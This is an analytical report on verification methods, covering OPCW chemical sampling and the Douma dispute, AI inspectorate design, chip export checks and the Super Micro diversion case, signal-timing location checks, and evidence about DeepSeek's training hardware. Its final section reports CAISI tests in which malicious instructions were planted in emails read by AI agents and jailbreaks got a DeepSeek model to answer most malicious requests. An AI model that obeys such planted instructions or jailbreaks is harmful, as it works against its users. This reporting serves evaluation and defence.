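Inspectors photograph the place where they take a sample, put it in a container with a numbered seal and record each handover. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, the inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own tests if it disputes the result. Staff at the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands check the seals, divide the sample and send portions to at least two designated laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status.

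Each laboratory also receives look-alike samples, some clean and some to which the OPCW has added a known chemical, without being told which is which. A laboratory that reported what its government wanted would risk reporting a poison in a clean sample. It would also need a laboratory in another country to make the same false report.

These rules protect a sample only after inspectors seal it. If someone cleans a room, moves an object or scatters a chemical before inspectors arrive, the evidence may be misleading even if every seal is intact and every laboratory agrees.

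### Douma

The attack in Douma took place on 7 April 2018, as Syrian government forces were retaking the town from rebels. OPCW inspectors first reached the site two weeks later. By then Syrian and Russian forces controlled the area, and residents had buried the dead, so the inspectors could not examine the bodies. They found two yellow gas cylinders, one on the roof terrace of an apartment building where many people had died and the other on a bed in a second building.

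The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to name a culprit, but the position of the cylinders was evidence of who was responsible. Only the government side had aircraft, so if the cylinders had fallen from the air, the government or its allies had dropped them. If someone had carried them in by hand, rebels might have staged the scene.

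In May 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an experienced OPCW inspector. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. That November WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that an edited draft of the mission's interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine and left out how small the measured traces of chlorinated chemicals were. In January 2020 Henderson told a UN meeting called by Russia that the final report reversed what the team had understood after its work in Douma.

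The OPCW asked outside investigators to look into the leaks, and in February 2020 it published their finding that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had played only a minor supporting role. The other inspector had belonged to it but left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias said that neither had seen all the evidence, and he stood by the report.

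This answered some of the criticism, because an assessment made without the later evidence deserves less weight than one based on all of it. But the investigators were looking for breaches of confidentiality and did not test Henderson's engineering. The dissenters' supporters could still say that the OPCW had answered a scientific objection with a finding about the conduct of the people who raised it.

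A different OPCW team, the Investigation and Identification Team, returned to the engineering question in its January 2023 report on Douma. The team was formed after states voted in June 2018, over Russian and Syrian opposition, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It drew on 70 environmental and biomedical samples and 66 witness statements, commissioned its own analysis of how the cylinders had landed, and considered whether someone could have staged the scene. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that gas from one of them had killed 43 people it could identify. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

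The 2023 report makes the stronger case, because it tested the staging theory against several kinds of evidence, while Henderson's assessment dealt only with the cylinders. Its one institutional weakness is that it came from a second team inside the same organisation, which is only one step above self-review on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for auditors. A wholly outside team could have gone further, but part of the physical evidence no longer exists. OPCW inspectors had sealed the two cylinders in 2018 and left them in Syria. In July 2021 the Syrian government, which had moved the cylinders without the OPCW's consent, told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them at the new site the month before.

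### Who would staff an AI inspectorate, and who would supply its intelligence

No international body yet inspects AI data centres. In one design described in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), developers would notify their own government or a designated international body before a very large training run. Companies that rent out computing power would check for this notice before giving access to their chips. The board leaves open who would employ the international body's staff, how it would be funded and whether it could refuse help from governments. The Security Council left the same questions open for UNSCOM in 1991 and spent much of the decade trying to settle them.

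Staffing an AI inspectorate would be at least as hard as staffing the inspections in Iraq. The people who can recognise a disguised training run mostly work for a few companies in a few countries, much as weapons specialists did. Borrowing them would get a new inspectorate started quickly but raise the same doubts about their loyalty. UNMOVIC's approach of employing inspectors directly and keeping a roster of trained experts looks better, but it takes years to build, and UN salaries would compete badly with what AI companies pay. Relying more on private auditors, as Brundage and colleagues prefer, would spread the problem across more organisations but not solve it.

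The Douma dispute suggests a simple rule that an AI inspectorate could adopt from the start. Any team member who disagrees with a report could file a signed dissent before it comes out, and the inspectorate would publish the dissent with a reply. Some dissents would be wrong, and governments would certainly quote them selectively, but published dissents would still do less damage than a leaked memo that readers first see without any reply.

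Intelligence would probably help with a narrower range of questions about AI than it did about weapons in Iraq. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unilateral checks, such as satellite pictures and spying, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state takes part. Unilateral checks can reveal what a country is doing in broad terms, including where it is building data centres and power plants, but they seldom show reliably what the chips in those data centres are computing. A tip might therefore lead inspectors to an undeclared building, but a tip about a particular training run would need much more testing.

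If a government gave the inspectorate a log that appeared to come from a rival's data centre and showed a forbidden run, inspectors could still use the IAEA's method. They would compare it with genuine logs from the same centre and period, and check whether the software versions, job numbers and staff names existed on the dates shown. They might have to get the genuine logs from the accused government, as the IAEA got letters from Niger, but here there may be no public record to check the logs against. A forger with access to one real log could also avoid the kind of crude mistakes found in the uranium documents. National AI evaluation institutes, which governments fund and direct, could supply useful test results too, but an inspectorate should treat those results as a government's evidence.

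### Letting rival states check the same evidence

The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees monitoring hardware as attractive partly because it is hard to find an auditor that every side trusts. A device on or near the chips could report their activity without an inspector present. The states involved would then need to trust the device, and the board says that several countries would have to examine its hardware and software for backdoors.

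The relay stations in Iraq show why that examination would have to be thorough. One government's technicians built, installed and maintained the equipment, and the commission that relied on it could not say what else it did. Ekeus thought Iraqi engineers would have found anything hidden inside. If Gellman's sources were right, those engineers missed an antenna despite having a strong motive and repeated access to the equipment. A backdoor in a modern chip could be far harder to spot.

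Another proposal is a neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together. Harack and colleagues make a similar site, a "mutually verified data center", part of one scheme that they think could work within a few years. Suppose state A says that its new model cannot help anyone design a chemical weapon, and state B doubts it:

- Engineers from both states inspect the building and its chips, and guards from both keep watch afterwards.
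- Both sides read the test program and agree on what it may reveal.
- A loads its model and B loads its test questions, and neither can see what the other has loaded.
- The program runs and gives both states the same result, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly.

This resembles the OPCW's practice of dividing a sample, except that a chemist can give a rival laboratory part of a soil sample without losing anything, while a state that gives its rival a copy of a model has given away the whole model. The evidence therefore has to be tested where it is kept, in a place that neither side controls alone.

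The board shares Scher and Thiergart's doubt that today's chips could protect such a test from a well-resourced state. It reports that expert estimates for developing monitoring hardware good enough to use between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, even though they assume developers will be able to spread a large training run across many small sites. They are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, which few armies would let a rival examine.

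The neutral centre also has the same weakness as the OPCW's seals. It protects whatever model state A brings, but A could bring a harmless one and use a different one at home. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to the computers A actually uses and records of what ran on them that A could not alter.

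## AI chip exports: inspections, shipping papers and location checks

Before inspectors can examine the computers a state actually uses, they have to know where its chips are. The United States already tries to keep track of the AI chips its companies export. It requires a licence to send the most advanced ones, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong, so smugglers have a reason to name a buyer elsewhere and then move the goods on. The government checks the stated destination through declarations by buyers, audits by sellers and visits by its own officers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had tried to get past all three checks by deception, and one of them has since pleaded guilty.

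### Who checks an exported chip

An export licence permits a particular sale and can set conditions on who uses the goods and for what. The buyer declares that it is the end user, the party that will keep and use the goods. The seller's compliance staff decide whether to believe this and may visit the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can also make an end-use check. It makes some checks before shipment to establish that the buyer is genuine, and most afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be.

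The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how a check after shipment works. Specialists pick out risky shipments from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the buyer, and a specialist rates the result:

- favourable, if the buyer is following the licence and the rules
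- unfavourable, if there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else
- unverified, if the officer could not finish, for example because the buyer refused entry or nobody could find it

Either of the two bad ratings should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also start a preliminary investigation. The officer usually needs the buyer's cooperation to enter the site. Kurland (2024), a BIS official, told a Senate committee that the bureau put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 because they failed to schedule checks in time.

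The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of all the checks. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that the bureau asked Congress for 1,077 new positions, including 40 export control officers abroad.

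In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, or about one in 10,000. A shipment of AI chips is presumably more likely to be selected, since BIS picks shipments that look risky and most exports are ordinary goods.

Selecting a shipment doesn't guarantee that anyone visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all 642 checks for China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had yet to rate them and send them to a supervisor, and half had been open for more than a year. Because of this backlog, 13 checks with bad results had not led to a watch-list entry. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's case system cannot send reminders.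 BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

This audit was a backcheck done on paper, and it found something BIS's own totals would not have shown. But the inspector general belongs to the same department as BIS, and BIS asked for redactions before publication. The public version gives the value of the goods in the 23 missed checks ($1.75 million) but omits what they were, so readers can't tell whether any were AI chips.

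### The Super Micro case

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 19 March 2026, names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The department stresses that the charges are allegations, and Liaw denies them.

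According to prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user, then had servers repacked and sent to buyers in China without a licence. Of those purchases, prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

| Evidence that the servers had stayed | Who relied on it | What prosecutors allege |
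|---|---|---|
| The buyer's statements that it was the end user | Super Micro's compliance staff | The defendants and the buyer's executives wrote them to mislead |
| Leases for data-centre space | Super Micro's compliance staff | The leases were false |
| Servers in a warehouse, August 2025 | Super Micro's auditors | They were non-working copies, and the real ones had gone |
| Servers in a warehouse, December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer | Some of the same copies, relabelled for the visit |

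Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to the charges described in Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (2026), the auditor in one audit was away enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense and received pictures of the servers from Sun.

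The auditors here were checking a customer on behalf of its supplier, Super Micro, whereas in Gujarat the factory paid its own auditor. Super Micro still had its own reason to want a clean result. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the customer provided 5 percent of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, so a compliance team that reported the customer would be asking its own employer to give up that revenue.

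The Commerce officer had no such stake, but if the indictment is right, that independence didn't improve the evidence, because the officer saw the same kind of copies in the same kind of warehouse. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun also allegedly lied to the officer during the visit. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the result, so it is unclear whether the officer believed what was on show.

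The department also does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. Its statement mentions surveillance cameras that recorded people preparing the copies, and messages in which the group allegedly discussed quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme. Neither the footage nor the messages were part of what the buyer chose to show its inspectors.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against both. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that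 the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, but a start-up news site is a weak source for a court date.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and controls and said it was cooperating (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the men deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Nvidia, which made the chips, says it follows export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware once it leaves authorised channels, according to Patel.

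Prosecutors have since brought other cases. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). In early October, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of servers to China.

### What a visit and a serial number can show

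Suppose an officer arrives on an agreed day with a list of 1,000 serial numbers and finds 1,000 boxes with matching labels. This shows only that boxes with the right labels were in the building that day. The labels might not belong to the machines inside, and the machines might not work. The boxes might have arrived the night before and be due to leave the next morning.

Switching on some of the servers would help if the officer chooses which ones. If one box in ten holds a non-working copy, a random sample of 30 has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, chance of missing them all. If every box holds a copy, one test is enough. A working server could still carry another server's label, so a better test would identify the chip itself. The officer's laptop sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built in at the factory, and the manufacturer's records show which chip has that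 key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

This would expose copies and swapped labels, but not real servers borrowed from another site for the day. To catch those, the officer has to arrive with little or no warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point from outside the field, comparing chip inspections with nuclear ones. But surprise visits are hard to arrange when the buyer has to agree to them and the nearest officer may be in another country.

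Inspectors can also ask why the servers are in a warehouse. AI chips lose value as newer ones come out, so a buyer storing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them needs a good explanation. If the servers were in use, the local electricity company would have a record of supplying their power, which the buyer would find harder to invent than a lease. A server with eight H100 chips, one of the Nvidia models in the indictment, can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers need about 10 megawatts.

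### Timing a signal

A location check replaces the visit with a measurement from a distance. It uses a landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier already knows, and works like this:

- The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
- The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
- The server stops the clock, checks the signature, and works out how far away the chip could be.

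The last step depends only on the speed of light. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply takes time t and c is the speed of light, the chip is at most c × t / 2 away, because the signal travels there and back. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its full speed, so the limit over an ordinary internet connection would be about 1,000 km. A verifier who suspects cheating should use 1,500 km, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

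An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive early, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. Forwarding the question from a decoy in Singapore to a smuggled chip in Shanghai wouldn't work, because the detour would delay the reply. But if the chip's key is stolen, a computer near the landmark server could use it to answer while the chip is somewhere else.

How much a reply proves depends on how far the server is from the places being ruled out. The Chinese mainland and Hainan are more than 1,800 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in either place. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip near Hanoi would have to answer a server in the city within about 0.9 milliseconds, including signing time, to show that it had not crossed the border. Each extra millisecond, whether from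 signing or from a busy network, adds 150 km to the possible distance.

A late reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. So is no reply, since a chip can't respond if it is switched off or disconnected from the internet. But if 4,900 of a buyer's 5,000 chips respond from the right area and 100 have not responded for two months, an officer knows which chips to ask about. Identifying those chips may be the method's most useful function for a bureau that makes fewer than 2,000 checks a year.

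A good reply to a location check also does not show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every chip there would pass its location check. US rules have started to cover this. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence before using chips it already has to start serving such a company. Enforcing that would require customer records, and perhaps records of what the chips compute.

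### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It moved slowly until the Super Micro indictment. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Despite the name, it need not be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, lists the options:

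- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from a US company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips
- timed signals through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves

The department can choose among them, so it could satisfy the Act with audits at the buyer's site, the kind of check that the Super Micro defendants allegedly used copies to prepare for. "Periodic" audits could also be announced in advance. Choosing them would produce more visits but not much better evidence, unless the department's rules also required short notice and tests of working machines.

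The committee's text also limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so the engineering dispute over feasibility matters legally. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account goes further than anything Nvidia has said publicly about its ability to locate its chips, but it is one side's memory of a conversation, and he wants the bill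 to pass.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers in November without endorsing them.

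### Privacy, sovereignty and who runs the server

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds that the Act forbids such things. But the clause it quotes only says that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer would still be free to add one.

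The group also argues that timed signals protect privacy. Each measurement reveals little, since the server receives only a signature and a delay, which show nothing about the chip's work. Over months, though, whoever runs the server would learn roughly where a customer's chips are, how many are switched on and when new ones arrive. A company might not want a competitor to know this, and a foreign government might not want the US government to know it about a data centre that its own ministries use.

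Foreign customers could respond to location checks by buying elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who opposes the measures, notes that foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts after Congress put commercial satellites under weapons-export rules in 1998. It adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is fair, but it involved strict licensing, a much heavier burden than answering a timed signal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, by contrast, expects Washington to approve more exports once it can see where the chips are. Neither side has much evidence yet about how buyers would react to location checks.

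Much of the objection depends on who runs the landmark servers. If Nvidia runs them, the seller is again checking its own customers, as Super Micro's auditors did, and it may be lenient with a customer who supplies a large share of its revenue. If the US government runs them, other countries have reason to fear spying, given the history of the camera relays in Iraq. An outside operator could run the servers and report only missing or misplaced chips. Buyers would still want their own engineers to read the software on the chip to confirm that it only answers the signal.

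## DeepSeek: a disputed compute claim and a rival government's evaluation

A location check might show which country a chip is in, but not which models its operator trained on it. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word for that. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, made the best-known claim of this kind in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training a model comparable to the leading American ones at about $5.6 million. Some people doubted the figure, and a US official later alleged that the company was using chips that American rules bar from China. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so outsiders can test parts of its account without its permission.

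### Checking the sum

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching it to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
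| Post-training, which shapes how it answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic that training needs. Each token costs about six operations for every weight the model uses: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the weights should change. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. For pre-training, then:

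- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour.
- Dividing by 3,600 seconds gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip.

The H800's rated speed is about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with the less precise 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for part of the work. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 35 percent of the first rating, or 17 percent of the second. These rates are plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek says it used would take 54 days to complete the reported pre-training chip-hours, which is consistent with its statement that pre-training took less than two months.

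One reason for doubt was a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, so it needs about 11 times the arithmetic to train on the same amount of text. The surprising part of DeepSeek's claim is that a model that uses so few weights per token works so well, and anyone can test that by running it.

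The calculation shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but false figures could be too. Outsiders can confirm the 37 billion from the published model, but the token count and the hours come from DeepSeek. If the company had used twice as much text and twice as many hours as it reported, the calculated speed would still be 340 trillion operations a second. The check can catch cruder falsehoods, such as a claim of 500,000 hours, which would have required about 1,800 trillion operations a second, close to the chip's theoretical maximum for 8-bit work.

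The sum also doesn't cover any other runs or chips, so a company could have published this table honestly whether it owned 2,048 H800s or 50,000 chips of various kinds.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek stated that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total is also calculated as if the chips were rented, although the report calls them "our cluster". Readers could easily miss these qualifications. Mintz (2025), an American law firm, wrote that DeepSeek's model had apparently cost a fraction as much to develop as its US rivals. That is a claim about the whole programme, whose cost the report never gave.

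In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1, a model it had built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering. CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) reports that the company put the cost at $294,000 and said it had used mainly H800s. The figure appeared in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, which is better than an unreviewed company report, but reviewers normally assess the submitted material and don't inspect a cluster. The $294,000 also covers only the step from V3 to R1, and "mainly" means that DeepSeek may have used other chips too.

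DeepSeek could lawfully get H800s until the United States restricted their export in 2023. Nvidia had created the chip after the United States restricted exports of its best ones in October 2022. DeepSeek has been open about wanting more advanced chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

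### Allegations about Blackwell chips

The most serious allegations concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper chips such as the H100 and H800. US rules bar their shipment to China. In December 2025, reports described smugglers taking Blackwell servers apart before delivering them to DeepSeek, according to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use before releasing the model. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond. China's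 embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the facts, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said the next day that she was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

In the DeepSeek case, an unnamed person made a claim based on an undisclosed source, and outsiders had nothing to examine. The UN's nuclear inspectors could at least compare the Niger uranium documents with genuine letters.

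A month earlier, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had made a different kind of allegation. He wrote that documents his committee obtained from Nvidia showed the company giving DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that China's military later used (Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). That help does not show that DeepSeek had banned chips. But the documents came from a supplier's files, which DeepSeek had no chance to edit, and a supplier's records of repairs and support calls could help an auditor test a claim about hardware.

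*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June officials were worried that Chinese firms had acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, a gap that new guidance was meant to close. If so, some of the chips may have reached Chinese companies without smuggling. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several US agencies approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist that month, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The delay suggests that political interests can lead a government to say less about a rival as well as more.

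### Traces in the published weights

Technical evidence appeared in November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His method relies on the random-looking numbers that a developer fills a model with just before training. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores put the same numbers in different places.

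Training then changes nearly all the numbers, but a few stay the same, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduce the unchanged numbers. He expected the best match by chance to be about 8 standard deviations above random noise. For the six newest models he identified as Blackwell, the strongest match for each was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

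He also ran the test on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports the results for two DeepSeek models:

| Model | Hopper chip (H100) | Blackwell chip (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Reproduced all 57,344 surviving values | Could not reproduce them |
| V4-Flash, April 2026 | No such matches | Reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly |

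Of the other 24 rows for V4-Flash, 16 matched closely and training had partly altered eight. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The V3 result supports part of what DeepSeek wrote in 2024, because it indicates that the model used Hopper chips. But an H800 leaves the same traces as an H100, which has always required a licence for export to China, so the test cannot show whether V3's chips were exported legally.

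For V4-Flash, the evidence has a good chain of custody. DeepSeek published the weights itself about seven months before the study, and anyone can download the same file and look for the same traces. DePue also excluded the only alternative he had found for this model, a specially configured AMD chip. How much the result proves is uncertain, because DeepSeek could have created the starting numbers on one Blackwell chip and trained the model on other chips. The chips could also have been in another country. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that renting them abroad was apparently legal at the time, and reports no comment from the companies involved.

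DePue's former employer competes with DeepSeek, so independent replication of his tests matters. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the findings. However, DePue did not name them, and both companies also compete with DeepSeek. DePue released his code, but by mid-November the public files covered only five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

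The method may also stop working now that developers know about it. A developer could generate the starting numbers on an older chip, or overwrite the surviving ones before release. The method also cannot be used on models from companies that keep their weights secret, including most of the leading American ones.

Unemployment Labs also estimates how many chips each final run needed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, the best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the method assumes that chips run at 35 percent of their rated speed. DeepSeek's own figures imply almost exactly the same rate, so the method was bound to produce roughly DeepSeek's number.

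DePue thinks the Chinese labs' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions of dollars. He doesn't give a separate figure for DeepSeek, and one can't be worked out from the model's weights.

### Estimating a data centre from outside

Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre even without a model to examine. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the building can use. Satellite pictures show the cooling units, building permits may list backup generators, and electricity companies' filings may give the size of the grid connection. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates the size of the largest AI data centres this way.

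Suppose pictures show 40 cooling units that can each remove 3 megawatts of heat. The site can then use at most about 120 megawatts. Each H100 uses about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the site could hold up to 96,000 of them, or fewer if some cooling units are spares. If the operator claims 20,000 chips, an inspector would ask what the rest of the cooling is for. The grid connection provides a second estimate that doesn't depend on counting the cooling units correctly.

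This works for very large sites, but the cluster in DeepSeek's V3 claim was too small. Its 2,048 chips would draw only about 2.6 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre without changing how it looks from above. The best evidence about the claim came from the weights. Pictures of Inner Mongolia could show whether a building of the right size exists there, but not whether it holds Blackwells.

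### What CAISI measured

DeepSeek also made claims about how good its models are, and the US government tested the models itself. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. CAISI has since tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

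| | September 2025: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026: GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Similar to a US model released 6 months earlier, or 4 months for cyber |
| Cost | A similar US model cost 35% less on average | DeepSeek was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Not compared |
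| Resistance to hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey planted instructions | Not tested | Probably better than other open-weight models |

The hijacking tests put malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, such as an email, and recorded whether the agent followed them. CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives rates for V3.1 of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the US models. CAISI's announcement described this as "four times as many", which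 is accurate but makes the difference sound larger than the percentages do.

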